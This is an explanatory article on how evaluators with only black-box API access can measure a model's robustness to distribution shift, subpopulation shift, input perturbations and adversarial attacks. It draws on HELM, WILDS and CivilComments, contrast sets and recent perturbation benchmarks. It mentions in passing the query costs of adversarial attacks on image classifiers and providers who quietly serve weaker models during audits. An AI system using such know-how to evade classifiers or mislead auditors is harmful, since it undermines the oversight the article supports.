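# What black-box access allows for measuring robustness to distribution shift and attacks

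## What does black-box access let an evaluator see, and what does robustness mean?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps working when its inputs differ from the ones its developers trained and tested it on. The inputs may differ by accident, as when a speech recogniser is given an unfamiliar accent, or because somebody is trying to make the model fail. Regulators, customers and academic researchers all have reasons to measure robustness, but most of them have only black-box access, which means they can send the model inputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), and read its outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes this as the usual position of outside researchers, while a company's own teams may see everything. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies,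 even black-box access depends on the developer's goodwill.

A black-box evaluator sees the model only as a function that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). A classifier that labels comments "toxic" or "fine" will normally give the same comment the same label every time. A chatbot normally draws each answer at random from a probability distribution that depends on x, so one query shows only one draw. If a prompt produces a bad answer one time in ten, an evaluator who tries it once will miss the problem nine times out of ten.

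The function f is whatever sits behind the API, which may be more than a single model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a black-box evaluator cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. If a toxicity API checks a list of banned words before it runs a neural network, the evaluator measures the two together, which may be all that a customer cares about. The function can also change during the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several practical obstacles, including model updates in the middle of an evaluation and providers who swap in weaker or compressed models, without telling anyone, when their servers are overloaded. A robustness figure therefore describes the system behind the API over the days of the test.

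### Levels of access

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor who also has the model's weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, can crash-test the car and inspect every component. There are steps in between, and what an evaluator can do at each, going mostly by the list of techniques in Casper and colleagues, is roughly this:

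| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text or a label | Test sets, attacks written by hand, automated searches that need only the answers |
| Grey-box: output probabilities | How likely the model held each possible output to be | Searches that can tell when an input has come close to changing the answer |
| Other grey-box | Some internal values, such as part of the activations (the intermediate results of the network's computation) | A partial look at how the model arrives at an output |
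| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients (how the output responds to small changes), and the ability to train the model further | Attacks steered by gradients, study of internal mechanisms, further training that brings out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Checks on what the model learned from, and tests aimed at what the developer left out |

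Each level of access from black-box to white-box includes the levels before it. Outside-the-box access is a separate dimension, since a regulator could hold all the training data but be unable to query the model. It is also a poor substitute for queries. Cen and Alur note that the same training data can produce many models, which may differ widely in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an evaluator cannot determine a model's behaviour from its training data.

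Authors define the levels of access differently. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) still counts an attacker who sees the probability of every class as black-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts a model's raw written reasoning under black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it under grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access and the logs of a deployed system as grey-box. A sentence such as "the auditors had black-box access" is therefore nearly useless unless the reader knows what each query returned. The safest definition is the narrow one that Cen and Alur use, in which the evaluator chooses inputs, sees outputs, and gets nothing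 more.

### Four quantities that share a name

"Robustness" is, if anything, even less clearly defined. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) found no proven metrics for it and no proper taxonomy. Part of the problem is that researchers disagree about whether the word means a level of performance or the absence of a drop in performance. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, defines it as the absence of a drop, and accepts that a model which does very badly on both its training data and its test data can therefore count as robust. By that definition, a toxicity classifier that answers "fine" to every comment is fully robust to changes in wording, because its answer never changes. Levels seem the better starting point, because anyone who has two of them can calculate the drop, which isn't enough on its own to recover the levels.

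Even then, people use "robustness" for at least four different levels. Suppose a newspaper pays for a toxicity classifier through an API that returns only a label. The classifier is right on 92% of comments under news articles. The newspaper now opens a forum about video games and wants to know whether the classifier will still work well there. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Let y be the correct label of a comment x, and let a(x, y) be the probability that the classifier's answer to x is correct. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same comment, a(x, y) is either 1 or 0.

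The newspaper might begin with average accuracy on the new distribution. If Q is the distribution of forum comments, this is

$$A_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,a(x,y)\,]$$

It draws a random sample of forum comments, has people label them, sends them to the API and counts. Say the result is 84%.

An average can conceal a group for whom the classifier works badly. Suppose nine comments in ten are in Standard American English, where the classifier is right 86% of the time, and the tenth is in African American English, where it is right 66% of the time. The average is still 84%. Worst-group accuracy takes the minimum over groups g, each with its own distribution of comments:

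$$A_{\text{group}} = \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q_g}\,[\,a(x,y)\,]$$

Here it is 66%, and average accuracy cannot fall below that if only the mix of dialects on the forum changes.

Small changes to a single comment are another matter again. Let T be a short list of alterations that leave the correct label alone, such as typing everything in lower case or swapping two letters, with "no change" as one of its entries. Then

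$$A_{\text{edit}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\Big[\,\min_{t\in T} a(t(x),y)\,\Big]$$

The measure now takes the minimum over each comment's versions before averaging, so a comment counts as a success only if the classifier gets every version right. The classifier could score above 80% on each version alone and still score 75% on the combined measure, because different edits cause errors on different comments.

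Finally there is the troll who wants an insult to get through and will rewrite it until it does. Let S(x) be the set of all texts the troll may send in place of x, provided a person would still give them the same label:

$$A_{\text{attack}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\Big[\,\min_{x'\in S(x)} a(x',y)\,\Big]$$

This is adversarial robustness. The formula is the previous one with T replaced by S(x), but T has perhaps five members and S(x) has too many to list. In image research, the set is usually easy to define. For example, *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* defines adversarial accuracy as accuracy on the worst input within a small fixed distance of each original. Text has no equally natural distance, so someone has to decide which rewrites count. The newspaper's evaluator can't test them all and can only search for ones that fool the model. Suppose the evaluator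 tries 200 rewrites of each toxic comment, and for 70% of the comments finds at least one that the model misses. Accuracy under attack on those toxic comments is then at most 30%, and it could be far lower because untested rewrites might also fool the model.

Papers often group edits with attacks. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides robustness into adversarial and out-of-distribution, and puts noisy prompts under the adversarial heading along with deliberate attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) uses separate measures for whether a decision survives small changes and for vulnerability to attack. It explicitly treats the share of attacks that succeed as an estimate of vulnerability only to the fixed family of attacks that the evaluator ran.

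If the attacker may use every edit in T, then A_attack cannot exceed A_edit, which in turn cannot exceed A_new on the same comments. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes adversarial robustness as a lower bound on robustness to every perturbation in the attacker's set. One adversarial evaluation is still not enough, because the bound covers only that set, and the slang of a gaming forum is not a rewriting of comments under news articles. The bound also requires the true minimum over the set. The worst result a search finds is only an upper bound on that minimum, so a search that finds few failures does not establish a lower bound on robustness.

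### HELM's choice in 2022

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the Stanford paper that introduced the HELM benchmark, treated thirty language models as interfaces that take in text and give out text. It kept only the properties that could be measured with that access, which included robustness but not interpretability. Of the four quantities above, it used accuracy under fixed edits to measure robustness, scoring each test item by the model's worst performance over a set of mild alterations such as misspellings and changed capitals.

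They gave brief reasons for leaving out the others. They wrote that measuring robustness to distribution shift or subpopulation shift requires test data with explicit domain or group annotations, and information about what the models trained on. Measuring adversarial robustness requires many adaptive queries, which are inputs the attacker chooses based on earlier answers, and they called this "not feasible in this evaluation". They considered human red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail, very relevant but hard to scale.

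Information about the training data is the only item on that list that is strictly a matter of access, and an evaluator can measure accuracy without it. The newspaper can still learn that its classifier labels 84% of forum comments correctly. But it can't tell whether this is performance under a shift, because the developer may have trained the classifier on gaming forums.

Group annotations are labels that an evaluator with enough money can often pay for without anyone's permission, although some facts, such as the background of an anonymous commenter, cannot be recovered. Liang and colleagues reported accuracy by group wherever their data sets had the groups marked, and classified this as fairness. Red teaming requires people's time.

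Whether an evaluator can use adaptive queries is mostly a matter of cost, which depends on how much of the model's output the evaluator can see. Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to an image classifier's inputs to get it to output a chosen wrong label. The median attack took 11,550 queries when they could see the probabilities of all classes, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. The success rate fell much less, from 99% to 90%. A commercial API for detecting indecent images charged $2.40 or more per thousand queries, they report. At $2.40, the median attack on one image would cost about $28 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with only the label. The whole of HELM used 17.4 million queries, about as many as six label-only attacks. These figures are for image classifiers in 2018 and don't show what attacking a language model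 would cost today, but they help explain why HELM, with thirty models to cover, did not run adaptive attacks. An evaluator with a single classifier to test could more easily afford them.

Newer evidence also supports treating the type of access separately from the number of queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained an auditor network to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditor network, going from a handful of queries to a hundred cut the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be estimated from outputs alone. In another task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed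 off the classifier's answer to one input as its answer to a different one. With labels alone, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it had.

Those were toy classifiers with five input features, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a language model, but the explanation should. All four robustness quantities are likewise properties of a model's outputs, so an evaluator with correct labels and unlimited queries could in principle compute them all without seeing inside the model. In practice queries are limited, and Casper and colleagues argue that the input space is so large that black-box methods miss failures that deeper access would reveal. The API might also give evaluators a different system from the one the public uses, in which case more queries would only measure the wrong system more precisely.

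Black-box suites have broadened since HELM. *aiXamine* (2026) gives separate scores for adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The adversarial score rests on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, two ready-made collections of altered test items. Because a fixed collection involves no search against the model under test, this score is closer to A_edit than to A_attack, despite its label. Liang and colleagues described their own measure more carefully, calling it "local" robustness and saying that the other forms mattered too. Their reasons explain why fixed edits were the feasible test for thirty models, but don't establish whether a model that passes will also hold up on new data or against a determined attacker.

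## What do tests with fixed alterations of the input measure?

A perturbation test estimates A_edit, accuracy under small edits. The evaluator takes a labelled item, makes k versions of it, sends each to the model, and scores the worst answer. If the newspaper tests six versions of 1,000 comments, it pays for 6,000 queries but only 1,000 labels, because the edits don't change the labels.

Liang and colleagues also limited the number of queries. In HELM's main experiments, each item had only two versions, the original and one that combined four edits: everything in lower case, "it is" contracted to "it's", up to a tenth of the words misspelled, and some spaces widened. Because the edits were combined, one can't tell from a failure which of them caused it.

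### Invariance and equivariance

Edits like these test invariance, or whether the model's answer stays the same. They can't detect a classifier that answers "fine" to everything, which scores 90% on both accuracy and robustness if nine in ten comments are fine. To detect it, the evaluator must test equivariance by making edits that change the correct answer, such as turning "you are an idiot" into "you are no idiot", and checking that the model's answer changes too.

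A short program can convert a million comments to lower case, but editing a comment so that its correct label reverses more or less requires understanding it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, therefore had researchers make the edits by hand. A contrast set is a group of items made by changing one test item slightly, usually in a way that alters the correct answer. For example, in a data set where the model decides whether an argument supports or opposes a claim, the researchers changed a claim about whether pupils should wear uniforms into one about banning uniforms. Most edits took one to three minutes, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for a thousand examples.

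On ten data sets, models at or near the state of the art at the time all did worse on the edited items. A classifier of film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and a reading-comprehension model fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on a score for overlap with the correct answer. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the data sets and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so these were at most slightly harder for people. The film-review classifier got both versions of a review right 77.8% of the time. Its error rates on the original and edited reviews, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost exactly the remaining 22.2%, which suggests that it hardly ever got both versions wrong. This would be expected if its typical mistake was to give both versions the same answer, because their labels are opposite and one of the answers must then be right.

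HELM used contrast sets for only two of its data sets, because the others had none. On film reviews, many models lost little accuracy under the automatic edits, but GLM, one of the most accurate, lost more than 8% on the contrast sets. A model can evidently handle typos and still miss a change of meaning.

Both kinds of test work best when the correct answer is short, such as a label, because the evaluator only has to check whether two strings match. Liang and colleagues left summarisation out of their robustness tests because they saw no uniform way to specify how the reference answer should change when the input does. If an article contains many misspelled names, for example, it isn't clear whether a good summary should correct or copy them. Two good summaries of the same article will also differ in wording, which an automatic score based on shared words would count as a difference in quality.

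### HELM's results

Across HELM's scenarios in 2022, accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated, with some large exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate of the thirty models on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, scoring 72.6%. Under the edits, its score fell to 38.9%.

Another exception came from a test of toxicity detection. Meta's OPT went from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mentioned Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments that mentioned White people. OPT was performing at chance on this task to begin with. Somebody who tossed a coin for each version would be right on both versions a quarter of the time, so 24.3% is about what guessing would give. The 8.8% is much worse than guessing, which means that the edits tended to turn right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy on the unedited comments, which was nearly the same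 for the two groups, gave no hint of this. (Edits applied to both groups' comments are a different matter from the differences that occur naturally in how groups write.)

### How much of a drop is chance?

Suppose the newspaper replaces its classifier with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time on each of six versions of a comment, and that its errors are random and independent. The chance that it gets all six right is

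$$0.95^6 \approx 0.735$$

The worst-of-six score is 73.5%, although no version is harder than any other. The chatbot would get the same score if the newspaper sent it the unaltered comment six times.

The formula for A_edit in the previous section takes the minimum over the probabilities of a correct answer, which here is 95%. An evaluator who queries each version once gets a single right or wrong answer in place of each probability, and the lowest of several noisy numbers is on average lower than the lowest of the true ones. More runs narrow this gap slowly. With ten runs of each version, the lowest of the six averages would still be about 86%.

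How far the score falls depends on whether the same items fail each time. If the chatbot's errors always fell on the same 5% of comments, its worst-of-six score would be 95%. In general, if the model has probability p_i of getting item i right, whichever version it sees, and the draws are independent, the expected score over n items is

$$W_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k}$$

Real models fall between the two extremes. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports results for a version of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on unaltered problems from a mathematics competition. The model got 70.4% of the problems right with one sample, 62.7% when two samples both had to be right, 55.3% with four, and 44.4% with sixteen. *CARM* explicitly warns against reading this worst-of-k score as robustness to distribution shift or attack.

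To control for random variation in the answers, the evaluator sends the unaltered item as many times as there are altered versions and scores the worst of those runs in the same way. If the chatbot also scores 73.5% on six identical copies, the edits had no effect on the score. If it scores 95% on the copies and 73.5% on the altered versions, the difference is due to its sensitivity to the edits. This control roughly doubles the number of queries, but without it a worst-of-k score is very hard to interpret for a model that samples its answers.

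*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used such a control on two small models. Repeatedly sampling the original question raised the failure rate, but altered questions raised it further in every setting. The researchers then ran each altered question that had caused a failure five more times, and most of the failures persisted. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) took ten completions of each original and each altered prompt and tested whether the pass counts differed by more than expected from chance, correcting for the large number of comparisons.

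Random variation between reruns is sometimes tiny. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial-style endpoints on tasks that required the model to call software tools, with the settings that control randomness held fixed. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of items changed between pass and fail across reruns. Changes of wording that kept the meaning produced a typical spread in scores 11 to 58 times as large as reruns did. For a system that steady, a low worst-of-six score indicates sensitivity to wording, even if no single edit is harder than the rest on average, because each failing comment has a particular wording that fails repeatedly.

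Controlling for randomness doesn't show that the *content* of an edit mattered. *Compared to What?* (2026) altered descriptions of medical cases, for instance by making the language sound uncertain, and compared the effects with those of plain paraphrases. Some effects were larger than sampling noise but no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. Without the paraphrases, an evaluator might have concluded that the models were reacting to the uncertain tone, when almost any rewording would have changed their outputs as much.

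### Results on newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent studies, altered eight standard benchmarks and tested open models along with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading commercial models of late 2025. The table gives the percentage points lost under the most harmful alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
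|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These results are drops in average accuracy rather than worst-of-k scores for each item, so the bias described above barely affects them. Word-level edits lowered accuracy by a similar amount for every model, while quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt mostly affected the open models. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of those changes probably occurred by chance because the scores were close, but they are still a reason not to choose between two similar models based on one clean benchmark.

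Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 when the model gets an item right under a given alteration and 0 when it doesn't. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

where V_item is the variation between items in their average score, and V_prompt is the average variation within an item as the wording changes. The share that belongs to V_prompt was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so any randomness in the answers ends up in V_prompt, and they accordingly call it an upper bound. The imaginary chatbot with independent 5% errors shows how loose the bound can be. Given enough versions, nearly all of its variation would count as sensitivity to the prompt, though it has none.

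Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that the type of edit matters more than its length. They altered one word in ten. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent characters, but only to 84.0% when they inserted fillers such as "um". They also found that damaged numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K. This casts doubt on the size of the drop, because swapping two digits turns 15 into 51, and no reader could recover the original. Such an edit changes the correct answer, so a model that solves the altered problem correctly is marked wrong.

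The same doubt applies more strongly to some broader suites. *AutoEvoEval* (Wu and Liu, 2025) applied 22 alterations to multiple-choice questions and reported an average drop of 7.3 points, mostly on models that are now old. The effect varied widely by alteration. Rewording the question lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, replacing the correct option with "None of the above" lowered it by 30.7, and reversing the logic of the question lowered it by 43.8, while adding relevant information to the options *raised* it by 9.3. Reversing a question is an equivariance test, and it can leave several options correct. A model that picked only some of them received 0.3 of a point, so some of the 43.8-point drop may come from the scoring. *LANTERN* (2026) similarly found that typos caused moderate losses and "None of these" caused much larger ones. It also found that larger models were not consistently more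 robust.

Figures from different studies are also hard to compare because each team writes its own code for "typos". According to *perturber* (2026), even small differences between these programs are enough to make the results incomparable. To address this, the paper provides a public catalogue of 68 alterations with fixed definitions.

### Does robustness follow from competence?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) conclude that models become robust as they master a task, and that measuring robustness separately may deserve less emphasis. They ran nine open models on 100 items from each of six data sets, in 24 configurations that varied the wording, the number of worked examples in the prompt, stray characters and the temperature (which controls how random the answers are). They counted an item as robust if all 24 answers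 agreed. Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in this measure.

They support this with a comparison to chance. On film reviews, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and fully consistent on 81% to 94% of items, whereas independent errors would have made them fully consistent on only 33% to 54%. But independence is a very weak baseline, because a hard review tends to be hard in any wording. Even on *CARM*'s unaltered mathematics problems, the worst-of-sixteen score was 44.4%, whereas independent errors at the same rate on every problem would have given about 0.4%. Beating that baseline shows that some items are harder than others, but not that a model has become robust to rewording.

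The correlation is more convincing, but it comes largely from comparing tasks on which the models average 97% with tasks on which they average 45%. Someone choosing a model usually has one task and several candidates of similar accuracy, and those candidates can differ widely in consistency. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' data, two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, yet the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. With 100 items, a gap of 22 points is unlikely to be luck. However, temperature varied along with the wording, so some of the gap might reflect randomness in the outputs rather than sensitivity to wording, and the study has no repeated runs to separate the two.

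One benchmark of questions about tables measures robustness by how little a model's score on an item varies. A model that is wrong every time therefore gets the highest possible robustness, because its score never changes. On the benchmark's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of the fourteen models listed, at 63%, but its accuracy was 4%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models, but Zhu and colleagues provide a counterexample among those too. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 90.8% on clean items without extended reasoning and 90.5% with it, but keyboard typos lowered its score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. The test used only 100 items from each of four benchmarks, so chance might occasionally produce a difference about this large. Romanou and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction when they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason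 step by step, which reduced its average drop from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Accuracy seems to be a good guide to which tasks models handle steadily but not to which of two similar models will cope better with messy input, so the newspaper would still have to run the test.

### Why a fixed set bounds failure from below

One wording that makes the model fail repeatedly proves that the model is fragile on that item, but passing every wording tested doesn't show that it is robust. Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having "solely negative predictive power", since nobody can label every input near a test item, and they note that this is also true of ordinary test sets and other perturbation tests.

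As with the newspaper's 200 rewrites, testing a fixed list gives only a lower bound on the share of comments that can be made to fail. If 25% of comments have at least one version in the fixed list T that reliably fails, the share for all the rewrites in S(x) could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. This holds only if the failures are reliable. With one run per version, the 25% may include comments that failed by luck, so the true share could be lower.

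Testing more altered versions of each task raises the bound. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) scored a code-writing model on the worst of one to ten altered versions, with random sampling switched off. The measured drop grew with the number of versions and began to level off, and the paper recommends five as a compromise between thoroughness and cost. Scores for the worst version are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of versions. Even after the drop levels off, kinds of alteration missing from the list could produce a larger drop. Romanou and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on inputs with two alterations applied in sequence. Some pairs produced drops of up to about 45%, far more than single alterations did, and the result depended on the order of the two. The 68 alterations in *perturber*'s catalogue make 4,556 ordered pairs, too many to run on every item, so an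 evaluator who wants the worst case has to search for it.

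## Why does measuring performance across subpopulations need annotated groups?

If the groups of users are few and known in advance, an evaluator can find the one on which the model performs worst by testing each group, without the search needed to find the worst wording of a comment. But the evaluator has to know which group each comment belongs to, and an API can't supply that information.

Let a_g be the classifier's accuracy on group g, and β_g the share of comments that come from g. If every comment belongs to exactly one group, then

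$$A_{\text{new}} = \sum_g \beta_g\, a_g \;\ge\; \min_g a_g = A_{\text{group}}$$

In a subpopulation shift, only the groups' shares β_g change, so average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. To estimate worst-group accuracy, the evaluator measures the classifier's accuracy on n_g labelled comments from each group and reports the lowest.

The floor holds only while the data within each group stay the same. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give a counterexample in *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets with naturally occurring shifts. They trained a model to recognise land use in satellite images taken before 2013. On other images from those years, it was right 69.1% of the time in Africa and 58.4% in Europe. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy was 32.3% in Africa and at least 55% in every other region. A regional breakdown of the older images would have put Africa among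 the regions where the model was most accurate.

### CivilComments

CivilComments, one of the data sets in WILDS, is close to the newspaper's problem. It contains about 450,000 comments on online news articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, several also marked which identities it mentioned, and a majority vote decided both labels. WILDS uses eight identities and divides the comments that mention each one into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups. These groups overlap, and many comments belong to none of them, so the lowest group score is not strictly a floor here.

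The groups are also based on who a comment mentions, not who wrote it. Evaluators can use them to check whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about Black people, but not whether it does worse on comments *by* Black people, which was the newspaper's concern about dialect.

A small language model trained in the standard way was right on 92.2% of the test comments, but on only 56.0% of those in its worst group. It was right on 57.4% of toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam. Only 520 of the 133,782 test comments are of this kind, so getting all of them wrong would have lowered the model's average by only about another 0.2 points. Giving toxic comments more weight in training lowered the average to 89.8% but raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%, so someone who compared only averages would have picked the model with lower worst-group accuracy.

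### Who draws the groups, and who labels them

The next table shows the percentage accuracy of another of their models, which they trained to balance its errors on toxic and non-toxic comments. The last column averages the accuracy on the two kinds of comment, weighted by how many of each are in the test set.

| Comments that mention | Non-toxic | Toxic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 92.6 | 69.2 | 90.4 |
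| Women | 90.0 | 73.7 | 87.8 |
| Men | 88.4 | 75.1 | 86.4 |
| Other religions | 87.4 | 72.0 | 85.1 |
| Muslims | 80.7 | 72.1 | 78.7 |
| LGBTQ people | 76.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| White people | 73.4 | 78.8 | 74.9 |
| Black people | 72.2 | 79.6 | 74.5 |

With eight groups, the model performs best on comments that mention Christians and worst on those that mention Black people. With 16 groups, it performs worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, even though its answers are the same. The finer division shows that the model makes different mistakes about different people. It flags 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and misses 31% of the toxic ones that mention Christians.

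Merging groups can hide failures in the same way. The "other religions" group combines Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and others, because larger groups allow more accurate estimates. A classifier that failed only on comments about Hindus could still score well on the merged group. Koh and colleagues dropped mental illness as an identity for lack of data, and warn that accuracy on comments mentioning several identities is hard to estimate from this data set.

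A good worst-group score doesn't mean that the model's flags are reliable, either. Of the comments mentioning Christians, the model in the table correctly flagged about 870 and wrongly flagged about 900, because harmless comments are much more common. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 data sets. On the data sets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, and worst-case precision is its lowest value. A newspaper that deletes flagged comments automatically would want to know both worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision.

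All of this assumes that the toxicity labels are right, but people disagree about toxicity. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) analysed 1-to-5 ratings of how offensive online comments were. Men's ratings averaged 1.77 and women's 1.58, and the differences between age groups were larger. Koh and colleagues leave open how much of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy comes from noisier labels in some groups. Training a model on one group alone would have helped them investigate this, but the groups were too small.

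Replacing the human annotators with a language model doesn't solve the problem. When Mehrotra and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the comments without examples, its confidence intervals for each age group's average rating contained the true average only 11.7% of the time. Adding a modest number of human ratings raised this to 95%. The team also tried assigning more of the human ratings to the age groups that the model represented worst. This reduced the error for people over 50 slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but the average error across age groups was 6.0 points, compared with 3.9 when the ratings were spread evenly.

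### The lowest of 16 noisy scores

Taking the minimum over groups creates the same bias as taking the worst of several runs. Suppose the newspaper has 100 comments in each of 16 groups, and the classifier is right 80% of the time in every group. The standard error of each group's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points. The lowest of 16 independent, roughly normal scores is on average 1.77 standard errors below their common mean:

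$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_{\text{group}}\big] \approx 0.80 - 1.77 \times 0.04 \approx 0.73$$

The newspaper would see a gap of 7 points between the average and the worst group, although the classifier treats all the groups equally well. (Overlap between the groups would make the false gap somewhat smaller.)

The false gap grows with the number of groups. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built the image data sets in *Stylized Meta-Album* by redrawing 20 kinds of subject in 20 visual styles, which gives 400 groups per data set. With 100 items in each of 400 groups, the false gap would be about 12 points. For data with many groups, they suggest tuning models on the average score of the M worst groups. That average varies less than a single minimum, but it is still biased downwards because the lowest scores include those lowered most by chance.

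To keep the false gap below d with 16 groups, each group needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.77\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{d}\right)^2$$

comments, where a is the common accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this is about 1,250 per group for a gap of 2 points and 5,000 for a gap of 1 point. Collecting them is the expensive part. In the CivilComments test set, about one comment in 257 is toxic and mentions one of the "other religions". At that rate the newspaper would have to draw some 320,000 comments at random to find 1,250 of them, and people would have to read every one. Koh and colleagues think that identity mentions are fairly easy to predict from the text, so a program could pick out likely candidates for people to check. The sample would then lack any comments that the program missed, and those might be the ones the classifier finds hardest too.

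Grouping people by several traits at once leaves less data in each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) analyses a set of diabetes records in which almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 people. If a model is 80% accurate, the standard error of its measured accuracy on a group of 25 is 8 percentage points.

If more data aren't available, the simplest correction is to simulate a classifier that is equally accurate in every group, using the real group sizes, and see how low its worst group's measured accuracy tends to be. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) does this for a related measure, how often a set of candidate answers includes the right one. The target was 90%, and the worst group averaged 85.6% to 88.4%. Part of that shortfall would appear even if the procedure met the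 target exactly in every group. In the newspaper's example, the simulated minimum is around 73%, so a worst group at 73% is no evidence of unequal treatment, but one at 55% would be strong evidence.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, correct the spread between groups instead. If Y_k is the measured score of group k, Ȳ the mean over K groups, and σ̂_k the standard error of Y_k, their estimate of the true variance between groups is

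$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(Y_k-\bar{Y})^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{\sigma}_k^2$$

In the example, both terms are about 0.0016, so their difference is about zero, which is correct. Confidence intervals for such an estimate are usually computed by repeatedly resampling the data, which adds more noise that needs its own correction. In simulations with 100 groups of equal accuracy, 95% intervals without any correction never contained the true value, while those with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time.

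The method was then applied to a model that predicts income from 1994 US census records. Without the corrections, the share of high earners the model identified seemed to differ by race and by age. With them, the data were consistent with no difference. This doesn't prove that the model treated the groups equally, because some groups were very small. The method also estimates only how much groups differ, and doesn't identify which one does worst.

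### Data that come with group labels

Most of HELM's scenarios had no group labels. One that did was TwitterAAE, a set of tweets in African American English and White English, on which Liang and colleagues measured bits per byte. If a text of B bytes consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) t_1, t_2 and so on, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it, then

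$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Lower scores are better. OPT did best of the thirty models on these tweets, but its score was about 40% worse on African American English (2.114) than on White English (1.506).

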